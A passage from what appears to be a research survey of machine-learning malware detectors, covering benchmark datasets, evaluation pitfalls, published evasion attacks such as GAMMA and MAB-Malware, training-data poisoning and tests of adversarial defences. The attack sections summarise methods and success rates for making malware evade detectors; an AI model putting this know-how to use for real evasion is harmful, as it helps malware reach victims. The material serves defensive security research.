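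Plain AUC, which does not depend on the proportion of malicious files, also fell, from 0.997 to 0.954. A random clean file outscored a random malicious one about 0.3% of the time in the ordinary test and 4.6% of the time with the challenge files, about fifteen times as often. (Joyce and colleagues also give the ordinary AUC as 0.995, which would make it nine times.) The challenge files are harder for the models than the ordinary malware, and harder even than malware from families absent from the training data, for which the PR AUC was 0.90 even though less than 1% of the files in that test were malicious.

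The challenge set does not measure resistance to evasion attacks, because nobody altered its files to fool Joyce and colleagues' models. Some of the files may have escaped the antivirus products simply because they were new. The set also omits malware that the products still missed at the second scan, since such files would count as clean. It is not mainly a test on future malware either, because Joyce and colleagues drew it from the whole collection period. In *Trouble With Time*, Raff and Kapoor (2026) count 4,868 Windows files in the set, of which only 605 appeared after the training period.

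### What each level of release makes possible

A dataset of features and labels lets outsiders train their own models and compare them with others on the same files. They can also attack a model, but only by changing the feature values directly. If the feature-extraction code is also released, they can use it to see how a change to a real file would change the model's input.

*RawMal-TF* (Bálik, Jureček and Stamp, 2025) publishes the malware files themselves along with their features, partly because researchers need original files to test real alterations. Original files also let researchers perform dynamic analysis and extract features that the dataset's makers did not think of. Disarmed files are less useful for attack research because researchers can't run an altered file to check that the malware still works, though they can see how its score changes.

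Trained weights let researchers run white-box tests and check claims about the model itself, such as whether a supposedly monotone network has any negative weights. Researchers can also run the model on their own computers and test as many files as they like.

Shared attack code lets others repeat an attack on the same model and then try it on a new defence. If they have to rebuild the attack from its description and their version fails, the defence may be strong or they may have made a mistake. Early neural networks for PDF malware looked robust for a similar reason, until Biggio and colleagues improved the search used in their attack.

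The three large Windows datasets differ in what they release.

| Dataset | Features and labels | Malware files | Clean files | Trained models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMBER | Yes | Through VirusTotal | Through VirusTotal | Yes |
| SOREL-20M | Yes | Yes, disarmed | No | Yes |
| EMBER2024 | Yes | Through VirusTotal | Through VirusTotal | Yes |

Joyce and colleagues supply code that lets anyone with a VirusTotal key download the original files, and code for building a newer dataset in the same way. VirusTotal's limits can still be an obstacle. Bálik and colleagues tried to label their files with its free service but gave up because it allowed too few requests.

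BODMAS, a dataset of about 134,000 Windows files, is only partly open. According to *Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage* (2026), anyone can download its features, but researchers must ask for the malware files and agree not to pass them on. Its makers do not release the clean files.

### Why open models look weaker

White-box attacks need a model's weights, so most published evidence of severe weakness concerns open models. This would be true even if commercial detectors were just as easy to evade.

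Repeated testing adds to the effect. Suppose each attack has a 10% chance of exposing a serious flaw in either an open or a closed detector. If researchers try 20 attacks on the open detector and two on the closed one, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 88% for the open detector and 19% for the closed one. Popular reference models attract many attempts. Joyce and colleagues found that about 18% of a sample of papers citing EMBER dealt with attacks. Researchers also tend to develop their attacks on these models, and an attack usually works best on the model used to develop it.

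Open reference models may really be weaker than commercial detectors, too. Anderson and Roth did not tune theirs, and Joyce and colleagues deliberately left room for improvement. Companies train on more data and combine the model with signatures and other defences. But researchers cannot tell from the difference in published results how much weaker the open models are. They would have to give the same attacker the same access to both kinds of detector.

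The datasets can favour either antivirus products or machine-learning models. Antivirus products would do very well on EMBER's malware because many of them had already detected each file. Every product initially missed every file in EMBER2024's challenge set, so almost any model would look better than the products did on that first scan.

### Random splits and unrealistic mixtures

Malware classifiers get inflated results when they are tested in the simplest way, which is to shuffle the files, train on most of them and test on the rest. New malware often belongs to an existing family, and shuffling puts some members of almost every family into the training set. In practice, a detector must also classify files from families that did not exist when it was trained.

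*TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) compared detectors' scores on shuffled data and on data split by date, using about 130,000 Android apps from 2014 to 2016. It tested two published detectors, Drebin and MaMaDroid, and scored them by F1, which combines precision and detection rate into one number between 0 and 1. With shuffled data, Drebin scored 0.91 and MaMaDroid 0.83. Training on the apps from 2014 and testing on those from the next two years lowered the scores to 0.58 and 0.32.

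They propose three rules for a fair test:

- All training files must be older than the test files.
- Clean and malicious files must come from the same period. Otherwise, a model can learn to recognise old and new software instead of clean and malicious software.
- The test set must contain a realistic share of malware, which for Android they put at about 10%.

BODMAS breaks the second rule because its malware dates from August 2019 to September 2020, while its clean files go back to 2007. The triage study therefore removes the older clean files from its analysis.

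The third rule matters because F1 depends on the share of malware in the test set. Consider a detector that catches 90% of malware and wrongly flags 10% of clean files. If 10% of 1,000 test files are malicious, it flags 90 malicious files and 90 clean ones, and its F1 is 0.64. If 90% are malicious, it flags 810 malicious files and 10 clean ones, and its F1 rises to 0.94. Pendlebury and colleagues found an even larger gap with a version of MaMaDroid they had trained on 90% malware. In time-ordered tests, its F1 was 0.96 when 90% of the test apps were malicious and 0.30 when 10% were.

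*TESSERACT* (Kan, McFadden and colleagues, 2024) later extended the test period to four years, training on Android apps from 2014 and testing on every month from 2015 to 2018. Drebin scored 0.85 with shuffled data but averaged only 0.50 over the 48 months. DeepDrebin, a neural network that uses the same features, did slightly better than Drebin in the first two years, a result that had earlier suggested that neural networks age more slowly. Over the whole period, DeepDrebin averaged 0.49.

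Windows detectors seem to age more slowly than Android ones. Kan and colleagues expected this because Windows changes less often. When they trained on the first three months of EMBER's 2017 data, the F1 score dropped at the start of 2018, but EMBER's makers had added harder malware for that year, so ageing explains only part of the drop. *AsmRAG* (2026) tested an EMBER-type detector on newer files, and its F1 fell from 0.948 on files from mid-2023 to 0.905 on files from the second half of 2024. Joyce and colleagues saw little sign of ageing in the twelve weeks after their training period.

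A shuffled test can still be useful, but *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) points out that it measures something different from a time-ordered test, and that only the time-ordered test shows how a detector will perform after a company installs it. Time-ordered tests require data from a long enough period, which LAMDA, an Android dataset spanning several years, was built to provide.

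### Unreliable dates and labels

Windows programs are hard to order by date because the timestamp in each one, which should show when it was compiled, is unreliable. Malware authors often falsify it, and some ordinary build tools replace it with an arbitrary value. Raff and Kapoor checked the timestamps in EMBER2024 and found obviously bad ones in 24% of the clean training files and 45% of the malicious ones. These include dates later than the file's first appearance on VirusTotal and values that more than a thousand files share.

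They then trained models to estimate when a file first appeared, but none could order the files usefully. The best rank correlation with the true order was 0.22, where 1 is perfect and 0 means no relationship. Researchers therefore depend on VirusTotal's records, which some cannot get. Ponte and colleagues, for instance, used compile timestamps to study ageing in their EXE-Bench benchmark because VirusTotal had only 33% of the files. Even VirusTotal's dates give only the latest time a program could have first appeared, since it may exist for months before anyone uploads it.

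Labels are uncertain too, because most datasets take them from antivirus products. *AndroTruth* (2025) reports that rescanning the malware in the Drebin dataset changed about 19% of the family names. A majority vote among products doesn't correct a mistake that most of them share. Labels of malicious or clean are probably more stable than family names.

But small errors in that distinction matter at strict thresholds. If one in 1,000 supposedly clean test files is really undetected malware, a perfect detector will flag it and appear to have a false positive rate of 0.1%. Researchers reduce such errors by leaving out doubtful files. Pendlebury and colleagues excluded apps that one to three antivirus products had flagged, which made up about 13% of their source collection. Those apps are likely to be harder to classify, and a company's detector has to classify them too.

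A model can also score well for reasons that have little to do with malicious behaviour. Tegegn and Rubin (2026), in *The Illusion of Success*, built an Android detector that uses only package names, the identifiers that developers choose for their apps. It performed about as well as leading detectors and sometimes better. Bettaieb, D'hooge and colleagues (2025), in *Simplicity Performs, But Should It?*, found that very simple models do well on several malware benchmarks because a few features dominate the results. They also examined EMBER's features in detail. High accuracy on such a benchmark is weak evidence of robustness, since an attacker may be able to change the dominant features without altering the malicious code.

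### Detectors that fail on another dataset

If a detector has learned what malware looks like in general, it should also work on a dataset from another source. Vieira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Transferability for Malware Detection*, tested this with six Windows datasets that all use EMBER's feature format. They trained decision-tree models on EMBER2018 and BODMAS together, selected the 384 most useful features, and tested the models on the other four datasets. These were SOREL-20M; TRITIUM, which contains ordinary malware from 2022; INFERNO, which contains malware built with tools that security testers use to imitate attackers; and ERMDS, which contains files from 2022 that its makers had obfuscated by disguising or packing the code.

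The table gives the share of malware detected at a 1% false positive rate by the best model trained on the original data, and by the same type of model after Vieira and colleagues added ERMDS to the training data.

| Test data | Trained on EMBER2018 and BODMAS | ERMDS added |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out files from the training datasets | 97.5% | 96.9% |
| TRITIUM | 96.3% | 96.0% |
| INFERNO | 86.5% | 86.2% |
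| SOREL-20M | 35.5% | 6.0% |
| ERMDS | 9.4% | Not tested separately |

The model transferred well to TRITIUM and fairly well to INFERNO, but it missed almost two-thirds of the malware in SOREL-20M and nine-tenths of that in ERMDS. Vieira and colleagues attribute the failures to changes over time, differences between the sources, and obfuscation. For SOREL-20M, the more likely causes are differences in how the datasets' makers chose and labelled their files. Age can hardly explain the result, because the files date from 2017 to early 2019 and so are no newer than the training data, and the model did well on TRITIUM, which is several years newer. SOREL-20M is not too hard to learn either, since Vieira and colleagues cite detection above 90% at a 0.1% false positive rate for models trained on it, compared with 14.8% for their own model at that rate.

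The ERMDS figures also show that a model can look good on one metric and still perform poorly. The model's F1 was 84%, but its AUC was 0.55, barely better than guessing. ERMDS doesn't provide an evasion rate, because Vieira and colleagues did not check whether their model detected the same malware before obfuscation.

Adding ERMDS to the training data did not make the detector more general. Performance on SOREL-20M fell sharply, but the result on the held-out files barely changed, so a researcher who tested only on those files would have missed the drop.

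## Laboratory attacks on open models

EMBER's decision trees and MalConv are free to download, and most laboratory attacks on Windows detectors target one or both of them. The attacks differ mainly in how they choose changes to the malware. Some calculate the changes from the model's weights. Others try many changes and keep those that help evade detection, train a second model to choose them, or transplant code from clean programs. Researchers had developed all four by 2021, and the 2026 experiments mostly apply them on a larger scale or to new targets.

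### Gradients of a known model

A gradient measures how fast a model's score changes as each input number changes. An attacker who has the weights can compute it and see which inputs to alter, and in which direction, to lower the score fastest. In gradient attacks on MalConv, the attacker applies this method to the learned numbers that represent each byte, then looks for real bytes whose numbers are close to the result.

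Early attacks evaded MalConv with small changes to malware files. *Creating Valid Adversarial Examples of Malware* (Kozák, Jureček and colleagues, 2023) reviews several of them. *Adversarial Malware Binaries* reported a 60% evasion rate while changing less than 1% of a file's bytes. Kreuk and colleagues reached 99%, and Demetrio and colleagues exceeded 86% by changing only a part of the file header that Windows keeps for compatibility with much older systems.

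Decision trees are harder to attack with gradient methods because they have no useful gradient. A tree's output stays the same until a feature crosses a cut-off, and then it jumps. *Evaluating Realistic Adversarial Attacks against Machine Learning Models for Windows PE Malware Detection* (Imran, Appice and Malerba, 2024) compared four gradient attacks with GAMMA, which relies on queries. GAMMA produced the most files that fooled both MalConv and a tree model, and it also changed the files the most.

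### Answers to queries

GAMMA adds content from clean programs to a malicious file and searches for the selection that minimises

g(φ(T(z))) + λ · (size of the added content)

The first term is the detector's score for the altered file. The number λ sets how much weight the attacker gives to keeping the file small. The search uses a genetic algorithm, which submits a group of altered versions to the detector, keeps the best ones, combines and randomly changes them, and repeats until it runs out of queries.

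*MAB-Malware* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2020) tested GAMMA on 5,000 malicious files, giving it only the classifiers' verdicts. GAMMA evaded MalConv for 63.6% of the files and EMBER's trees for 50.0%. Surprisingly, giving it the scores as well made little difference and sometimes lowered the rate. These rates depend on the set-up. In a later test cited in *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (Košťál and Jureček, 2026), GAMMA evaded the trees for 74.3% of files.

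### Policies learned by trial and error

In a reinforcement learning attack, a program called an agent chooses a change to a malware file from a fixed list, observes the detector's response, and receives a reward if the file passes. Over many files it learns a policy, or rule for choosing the next change. *Learning to Evade Static PE Machine Learning Malware Models via Reinforcement Learning* introduced one such system, Gym-Malware, in 2018. In tests on 200 files, it evaded a tree model for 10% to 24% of them. Choosing changes at random lowered the evasion rate by only about two percentage points.

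Song and colleagues found that Gym-Malware did no better than random choice with 60 attempts per file. They blamed the way it assigned rewards. When a file evaded detection after several changes, the agent rewarded all of them, although one or two were usually enough. It also kept no record of which added content had worked.

Their own system, MAB-Malware, treats each combination of a change and its content like a slot machine with an unknown chance of paying out. It keeps two counts for each combination, α for successes and β for failures, both starting at 1, so the estimated chance of success is

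α / (α + β)

MAB-Malware usually picks combinations with a high estimated chance of success, but it includes enough randomness to try less familiar ones too. After a success, it removes the changes one by one and credits only those the file needed to evade detection. On the same 5,000 files, it evaded MalConv 97.7% of the time and the tree-based classifier 74.4%.

| Attack | Malicious files in the test | Evasion of a tree model | Evasion of MalConv |
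|---|---|---|---|
| Gym-Malware | 200 | 10–24% | Not tested |
| GAMMA, run by Song and colleagues | 5,000 | 50.0% | 63.6% |
| MAB-Malware | 5,000 | 74.4% | 97.7% |
| Kozák and colleagues | 2,000 | 53.8% | 11.4% |

Kozák and colleagues trained their agent only against the decision trees, so its 11.4% evasion rate against MalConv measures transfer to a model it had not trained against. Song and colleagues, by contrast, report transfer rates above 80% between machine-learning detectors. Transfer evidently depends a lot on the attack.

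The attacker's choice of learning algorithm also affects the evasion rate. *MERLIN* (2022) evaded EMBER's trees for 67% of files with one algorithm and 80% with another, using about eight changes per file. The same kind of search can also alter clean programs so that detectors flag them. According to *Combining Generators of Adversarial Malware Examples to Increase Evasion Rate* (2023), an earlier version of Kozák's system did this with success rates of 3.5% against the trees and 14.3% against MalConv. An attacker who could do this often enough would make a detector useless by causing too many false alarms.

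### Code transplanted from benign apps

GAMMA copies content that the altered program never executes. In the Android experiment that accompanied their constraints on real-file attacks, Pierazzi and colleagues instead transplanted working code. Their attack searches benign apps for pieces of code containing features the model associates with clean software, then copies each piece into the malicious app along with whatever else it needs. The extra features this brings in are the side effects η in their formula.

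Pierazzi and colleagues' attack evaded both a linear classifier that used Drebin's features and a hardened version of that classifier. They generated thousands of altered apps, taking a few minutes each on average. The results are harder to compare with those of the Windows attacks because the file format and the detectors differ.

### A dataset of altered malware

Košťál and Jureček applied five existing tools to the malware in RawMal-TF: GAMMA, MAB-Malware, Kozák's system, and two others that also learn which changes to make, Pesidious and MalwareTotal. They ran MalwareTotal twice, once against EMBER's trees and once against the EMBER2024 model. When several tools altered the same file, the researchers kept the version with the lowest EMBER score, preferring those that had grown by no more than half.

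RawMal-TF labels some of its files by malware family and others by type, such as trojan or spyware. Košťál and Jureček processed the two parts separately.

| | Labelled by family | Labelled by type |
|---|---|---|
| Original malicious files | 44,607 | 34,327 |
| Originals that EMBER detected | 18,750 (42.1%) | 25,204 (73.4%) |
| Of those, files that evaded EMBER after alteration | 18,441 (98.35%) | 23,239 (92.20%) |
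| Altered files in the published dataset | 44,347 | 33,596 |
| Files that EMBER missed before alteration but detected afterwards | 3,001 | 218 |

The evasion rates cover only the files that EMBER detected before they were altered, which are fewer than half of those labelled by family. The published dataset also includes altered versions of the files EMBER missed, and in about 3,000 cases the alteration caused EMBER to flag the file. Pesidious, which targeted a different detector, produced all but one of these newly flagged versions.

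The rates also combine the success of all the tools. Košťál and Jureček selected the 44,347 family-labelled files from 106,394 candidates by taking the best according to EMBER's own score. This helps a defender judge how bad attacks could get, but an attacker with only one of the tools would probably succeed less often. The detection threshold adds uncertainty because they took the value of 0.871 from the 2017 version of EMBER and used it with the 2018 model without remeasuring its false positive rate.

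EMBER2024 detected 97.6% of the original family-labelled files, compared with EMBER's 42.1%, and none of the tools that Košťál and Jureček tried against it had much success. A 98% success rate against a 2018 reference model is therefore much weaker evidence about a current one, even when both are decision trees.

### What mislabelled files do to training

Košťál and Jureček also tested poisoning. In their scenario, altered malware spreads, and whoever labels the next training set mistakes it for clean software. To simulate this, they trained new tree models on RawMal-TF's features, adding altered malware to the training data and labelling some or all of it as clean. They trained 99 models for each part of the dataset, varying the amount of added malware and the share with wrong labels, and measured how many other altered files each model missed.

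On the family-labelled files, a model trained without any added malware missed 26.1% of the altered test files. When mislabelled malware made up 0.5% of the training data, the model missed 92.8%. Its F1 score on ordinary test files was 0.996 in both cases, so a routine accuracy test would not have revealed the problem. Correctly labelled additions reduced the number of misses. On this part of the dataset, the added files became harmful once about a fifth of them were mislabelled.

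The jump from 26.1% to 92.8% is probably larger than a company would see. The starting figure is low largely because the family-labelled files are very similar to one another. When Košťál and Jureček tested the model trained on them against the type-labelled files, it detected only 27.5% of the ordinary malware. The model trained on the type-labelled files missed 72.9% of altered files even without poisoning.

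The same tools produced the altered files for both training and testing. The model could therefore have learned to treat traces of those tools as signs of clean software, and the experiment doesn't show whether poisoning would also hide malware altered in other ways. Some faulty files from Pesidious also remained in the data, though Košťál and Jureček expect their effect to be minor. The 92.8% figure also depends on every added file being mislabelled, which is unlikely if the labels come from several good antivirus products, since most leading products resisted these attacks.

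### Added imports

In *Learning to Look Benign*, Dautartas, Kurasova and colleagues (2026) attacked a detector that uses only the list of Windows functions a program imports. Their dataset has 3,799 programs, of which 678 are malicious and the rest fall into five categories, such as office software and security tools. The detector combines four classifiers to assign each program to one of these six classes. Two of the four are random forests, which are built from decision trees and have no useful gradient.

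Dautartas and colleagues worked around this by training a neural network to imitate the detector. They used the network's gradients to train a generator that ranks the imports a file lacks by how much each would help that file pass as one of the benign categories. The attack adds the highest-ranked imports and removes nothing. For comparison, they also tried adding the most common imports of the same category, and adding imports picked at random. The table gives the share of malware the detector still caught, averaged over 20 runs.

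| Imports added | Chosen by the generator | Most common in the category | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87.5% | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| 5 | 75.0% | 83.7% | 87.2% |
| 20 | 30.0% | 69.0% | 87.2% |
| 50 | 5.4% | 49.5% | 85.3% |

Adding random imports had almost no effect, so the choice of imports mattered far more than their number. Of the files that got past the detector with 20 added imports, 99% were assigned to the attack's target category.

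These figures include malware that the detector missed from the start, unlike the evasion rates reported by Košťál and Jureček. Detection fell from 87.5% to 30.0% with 20 imports, so roughly 66% of the originally detected files evaded detection. With 50 imports, about 94% did, close to the figures for the altered RawMal-TF files. But each run tested only about 100 malicious files, and the results with 20 imports had a standard deviation of 18 percentage points across runs.

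The two experiments also differed in their attacks and detectors. Košťál and Jureček altered tens of thousands of real files in many ways. Dautartas and colleagues mostly edited lists of imports in feature space and built only ten altered programs, which they submitted to commercial scanners. Dautartas and colleagues' detector picks the most likely of six classes, while EMBER flags a file only if its score passes a strict threshold, which makes it easier to evade.

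The attack on imports needed a lot of access. Dautartas and colleagues describe an attacker who knows the features and has similar training data but not the model's weights. However, they trained their imitation model on the probabilities the detector gave for every training file. A deployed product that returned only verdicts would provide much less to learn from, and they leave open whether the attack would work against one.

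### Whether the altered files still run

An altered file that crashes is no use to an attacker, but many researchers don't check for this. Kozák and colleagues reviewed eleven earlier attacks and found that for seven of them, researchers had not tested whether the files still worked. For three, they had run the files in a sandbox, a closed environment for observing programs, and for one they had checked the files by hand.

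Before using any change in an attack, Kozák and colleagues tested it on 100 clean programs. They ran the original and altered versions three times each and compared the actions that the sandbox recognised, the system functions the programs called and the processes they started. A program passed if at least two of these three measures agreed by 95% or more. They used clean programs because malware may detect a sandbox and do nothing, so the two versions would look identical even if the change had broken the malware.

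Depending on the change, the number of programs that still worked ranged from 4 to 100 out of 100 with Gym-Malware, 42 to 99 with Pesidious, 75 to 100 with MAB-Malware, and 66 to 100 with Kozák's own system. In a similar test, Song and colleagues found that a single change by Gym-Malware broke more than 60% of files or altered their behaviour, compared with less than 4% for MAB-Malware.

Small failure rates add up when an attack makes several changes to a file. If each change leaves 95% of files working and the failures are independent, only about 66% still work after eight changes. Testing changes one at a time, as Kozák and colleagues did, doesn't measure the combined effect.

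Strictly checking that altered files still work would lower some published evasion rates much more than others. If 60% of Gym-Malware's altered files are broken, and broken files evade as often as working ones, its best rate drops from 24% to about 10%. MAB-Malware's 74.4% should fall much less, because the system tests each file that evades detection and puts the original back in the queue if the behaviour has changed. Working files can evade at high rates, at least against EMBER's tree-based classifier.

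Košťál and Jureček did not check whether their altered files work, so their figures of 98.35% and 92.20% are upper limits. Pesidious supplied 47.5% of the family-labelled files. Before publishing the dataset, Košťál and Jureček found that Pesidious had sometimes returned the same output for different malicious programs, 332 times in the family-labelled part and 2,143 times in the other. They replaced these files, since one file could not have preserved the functions of several different programs. Less obvious faults would show up only when someone runs the files.

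Dautartas and colleagues argue, based on how they added the imports, that their ten altered programs still work, but they do not report running them. Adding imports was the riskiest change in Kozák's own system, where 34 of 100 programs failed the check. Dautartas and colleagues used a different method, which may be safer.

Sandbox tests can also be too strict, since even an unaltered program may behave differently from one run to the next. *Tarallo* (2025), a study of attacks on detectors that watch a program's behaviour, compared five runs of each original with five runs of the altered version. The behaviour matched in 89% of cases, and some of the remaining differences may have been due to chance.

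### One model and a product with several layers

A high evasion rate against a static model shows that the model can't be the only defence, but it doesn't measure what share of malware would get past a product that also uses signatures and dynamic analysis. Evasion of one model often transfers poorly. Kozák's learned policy had an average evasion rate of only 2.3% against leading antivirus products, compared with 11.7% for random changes.

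In *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System*, Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues (2026) built an open detector with three layers. The first layer has 236 signatures for known malware and a list of known clean files. The second is a tree model that uses EMBER's features. The third runs the program in an emulator and gives a record of its behaviour to a neural network. They set the whole system to a false positive rate of about 1% and altered 700 malicious files with GAMMA and a simpler attack that appends bytes, allowing at most 500 queries per file.

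The signatures stopped about 75% of the attacks when the attacker didn't know them, even if the attacker had an exact copy of the tree model. Some of the content GAMMA copied from other programs triggered signatures by itself. The signatures stopped only about 25% of the attacks when the attacker knew them and could avoid them. Much of the protection therefore came from the signatures, which don't use machine learning, and it depended on keeping them secret.

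Robustness also depends on how the layers are connected. In the most robust version, every file that the first two layers neither flag nor recognise as clean goes on to the emulator. This takes more than four seconds per file on average. Faster versions clear a file immediately if the tree model gives it a very low score, so an attacker who can push the score low enough bypasses the third layer. One of the fastest caught about 96% of unaltered malware, but its third layer stopped almost none of the attacks that had got past the first two. Ponte and colleagues had trained that layer on only 3,373 behaviour records, compared with 67,611 for the most robust version.

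A test on a single model can also make a product look safer than it is, because an attacker can concentrate on the files that get past every layer. Ponte and colleagues did not test such an attacker because waiting for the emulator after every query would have taken too long. They attacked the earlier layers or a substitute, then submitted the resulting files to the whole system. They also did not disguise the programs' behaviour. An attacker who waited for the emulator or disguised the behaviour might get more files through. Even the attacks that failed slowed the detector down, because the altered files were larger and more of them reached the emulator, which needs about eight seconds per file.

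## Laboratory tests of defences

A detector can withstand a laboratory attack because the defence is strong or because the attack is weak. Biggio and colleagues ran into this problem with PDF malware, as did later researchers with several Android defences. A low evasion rate is therefore little evidence of robustness unless the attack was strong.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training attacks a model throughout its training so that it learns to resist. In the usual formulation, training looks for the weights θ that minimise the average, over all training files, of

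max L(x′, y; θ), where x′ differs from x in at most ε features

Here y is the correct label of file x, and L is the loss, which is large when the model is wrong. For each malicious file, the procedure searches for the allowed change that gives the largest loss. It then adjusts the weights so that the model classifies the changed file correctly, and repeats both steps many times. A simpler method, adversarial retraining, adds a batch of altered files to the training data.

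Bostani, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2024), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training on Malware Classifiers*, trained more than 1,000 Android malware detectors to find out when adversarial training works. They used linear support vector machines, small decision trees and deep neural networks, and two datasets of about 150,000 and 323,000 apps. Each model used one of two feature sets. The Drebin set covers 10,000 text strings, most of which are absent from any given app. The RAMDA set has only 379 hand-picked features, such as permissions and sensitive system calls.

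Four attacks supplied the altered examples for training. PGD and JSMA use gradients to edit the feature list, without checking whether a working app could have the resulting features. PGD's changes fool the model with higher confidence than JSMA's. PK-Greedy and EvadeDroid make only changes that are possible in a real app. PK-Greedy, which comes from the code-transplant work of Pierazzi and colleagues, uses the model's weights, and EvadeDroid uses only its outputs. Bostani and colleagues then tested the trained models with PK-Greedy and EvadeDroid on 1,000 malicious apps.

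Some models resist an attack fairly well before any adversarial training, so comparing final robustness can mislead. Bostani and colleagues therefore calculate

relative gain = (R_after − R_before) / (100 − R_before) × 100

where R is the percentage of attacked malware that the model still detects. A model that improves from 40% to 70% has gained 30 of a possible 60 points, a relative gain of 50%.

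By this measure, the smaller input made training more effective. Bostani and colleagues trained neural networks with JSMA at 20 budgets. Against PK-Greedy, 12 of the 20 networks with Drebin features had a relative gain above 50%, compared with 17 of the 20 with RAMDA features. The next table gives the neural network's absolute gain in robustness, in percentage points, for each attack used in training. The budget was 50 changed features, except for EvadeDroid training on Drebin features (80) and PK-Greedy training on RAMDA features (90).

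| Attack used in training | Drebin features, tested with PK-Greedy | Drebin features, tested with EvadeDroid | RAMDA features, tested with PK-Greedy | RAMDA features, tested with EvadeDroid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 32.6 | 27.6 | 47.4 | 59.4 |
| JSMA | 59.3 | 48.4 | 51.2 | 65.4 |
| PK-Greedy | 63.6 | 0.3 | 63.2 | 31.0 |
| EvadeDroid | 0.0 | 17.7 | 86.0 | 84.8 |

With Drebin features, training on a realistic attack made the network resistant to that attack and almost no others. Training with PK-Greedy greatly improved resistance to PK-Greedy, but a test with PK-Greedy alone would not have shown that EvadeDroid, which needs far less knowledge of the classifier, still worked as well as before. Training with JSMA gave broader protection, even though its examples need not correspond to real apps. With RAMDA features, training with EvadeDroid gave the best protection against both PK-Greedy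 and EvadeDroid. Bostani and colleagues explain this by noting that the features EvadeDroid changed during training were often the ones PK-Greedy changed in the test.

These results suggest that the benefit of training on realistic rather than unrealistic examples depends on the features and the model, whereas earlier studies had concluded that realistic examples make detectors more robust. Training with stronger attacks didn't reliably produce more robust detectors either. Training with JSMA gave a more robust model than training with PGD in half of the 240 comparisons on the smaller dataset.

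Realistic examples have a clear advantage in accuracy on unaltered files. The linear model with Drebin features had an F1 of 86.1 before adversarial training, 72.6 after training with PGD at a budget of 100 changes, and 85.1 with PK-Greedy at the same budget. The neural network's F1 did not fall with either attack. Using more altered examples made most models more robust but further reduced the linear model's accuracy. Bostani and colleagues recommend deep networks for adversarial training, and linear models only with small budgets or weak attacks.

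Some of the results are unstable. A decision tree with RAMDA features had a relative gain of 58.1% against PK-Greedy at a training budget of 50 changes, 18.8% at 55 and 49.2% at 60. The dip has no obvious cause. Bostani and colleagues found that the same model can score differently from one training run to the next, and for large studies they recommend a fixed random seed instead of repeated runs. A fixed seed makes a result reproducible, but without repeated runs researchers can't tell how much of the result is due to chance.

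Bostani and colleagues did not repeat every experiment because of the computing time required. PGD and JSMA take less than a tenth of a second to alter one example, while the realistic attacks take more than 200 seconds on a real app. The researchers cut this to about one second by working out in advance how each change affects the features, but one pass through the training data with PK-Greedy could still take 15 hours. Training a single model took between 4 and 140 hours, and the whole study took more than six months. Testing every combination of their settings would have required nearly 27,000 models. A company that retrains its detector every month could use the faster attacks but would have trouble with the realistic ones.

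### Why a defence needs an adaptive attack

Some defences add a second model, an adversary detector, which looks for signs that someone has altered a file to fool the first. A malicious file gets through only if the malware detector calls it benign and the adversary detector's score stays at or below a threshold τ. An oblivious attack tries to fool only the malware detector, and the adversary detector may then catch the result. An adaptive attack takes both into account by minimising

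L_malware(x′) + C · L_adversary(x′)

The first term is small when the malware detector classifies the file as benign, and the second is small when the adversary detector does not flag it. If C is too small, the attack gives too little weight to evading the adversary detector, and if it is too large, too little to evading the malware detector, so the attacker searches for a value in between.

A defender who tests only with oblivious attacks assumes that attackers will never find out about the second model. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Adversarial Defenses in Malware Detection Systems*, Jafari and Shameli-Sendi (2025) built σ-binary, a white-box attack that targets both models. They also fixed a problem with gradient attacks on Android detectors, where the features are ones and zeros but gradients produce fractions that the attacker has to round.

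Some attacks compute fractional changes to features that can only be absent (0) or present (1), and rounding these values can undo the attack. For example, if raising three absent features to 0.4, 0.45 and 0.3 would fool the detector, rounding at 0.5 returns all three to 0. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi instead sort the features by the size of the change and switch them fully, one at a time, until the file evades detection. With the older Carlini and Wagner (CW) attack, this raised the evasion rate against an undefended neural network to 100%, compared with 49.45% for the better of two common rounding methods. Against PAD-SMA, the strongest defence in the study, the rate rose from 8.25% to 36.82%. The defence had not changed, so the lower rate reflected a flaw in the attack.

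The σ-binary attack also tries to change as few features as possible. A plain count of changes has no useful gradient, so the attack replaces it with

Σ δᵢ² / (δᵢ² + σ)

where δᵢ is the change to feature i and σ is a small positive number. Each term is 0 for an unchanged feature and close to 1 for a clearly changed one, so the sum approximates the count while remaining smooth. When the search settles down, the attack explores the area around the decision boundary for a version that still passes after rounding.

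Jafari and Shameli-Sendi ran the attack on an undefended network and seven defences, using 23,196 Android apps from 2011 to 2018. Four of the defences (KDE, DLA, DNN+ and ICNN) combine an ordinary network with an adversary detector. Changing fewer than 10 features let more than 90% of files evade each of these four, and changing 20 let all files evade them. AT-rFGSM and AT-MaxMA use adversarial training, and PAD-SMA combines it with an adversary detector. The table gives evasion rates for these three defences when the attacker could change any number of features.

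| Defence | PGD | σ-zero | σ-binary |
|---|---|---|---|
| AT-rFGSM | 89.21% | 85.95% | 99.45% |
| AT-MaxMA | 91.75% | 92.56% | 96.62% |
| PAD-SMA | 79.90% | 79.64% | 94.56% |

In an earlier evaluation of PAD-SMA, 15 gradient attacks were run with no limit on changes, and none evaded it for more than 16.55% of files. The new attack evaded it for 36.34% of files with fewer than 10 changes and 89.79% with 50. PGD, an established method, also reached 79.90% in the new evaluation, so most of the increase seems to come from more thorough testing and a smaller part from the new method. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi gave the gradient attacks 10,000 steps per file and tuned the attack settings to each defence. They say earlier evaluations often used few steps and the same settings throughout.

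Adversarial training still had some value, because an attacker needed many more changes to evade PAD-SMA reliably than to evade the models with only an adversary detector. However, PAD-SMA was only slightly more robust to large changes than AT-MaxMA, needed much more computing power, and misclassified more benign apps. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi set every adversary detector's threshold to mark the top 5% of validation files as suspicious. If a company treated every suspicious file as malware, the false positive rate could be far above the 0.1% that many detection tasks need.

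All these attacks operated in feature space. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi left out features that are very easy to modify, such as package names, and used an approximate method for turning feature changes back into changes to an app. They did not build and run the altered apps. Side effects of the changes could make some attacks fail, so 94.56% is closer to a worst case than to the success rate of real malware authors. It still refutes a claim that the model itself resists gradient attacks.

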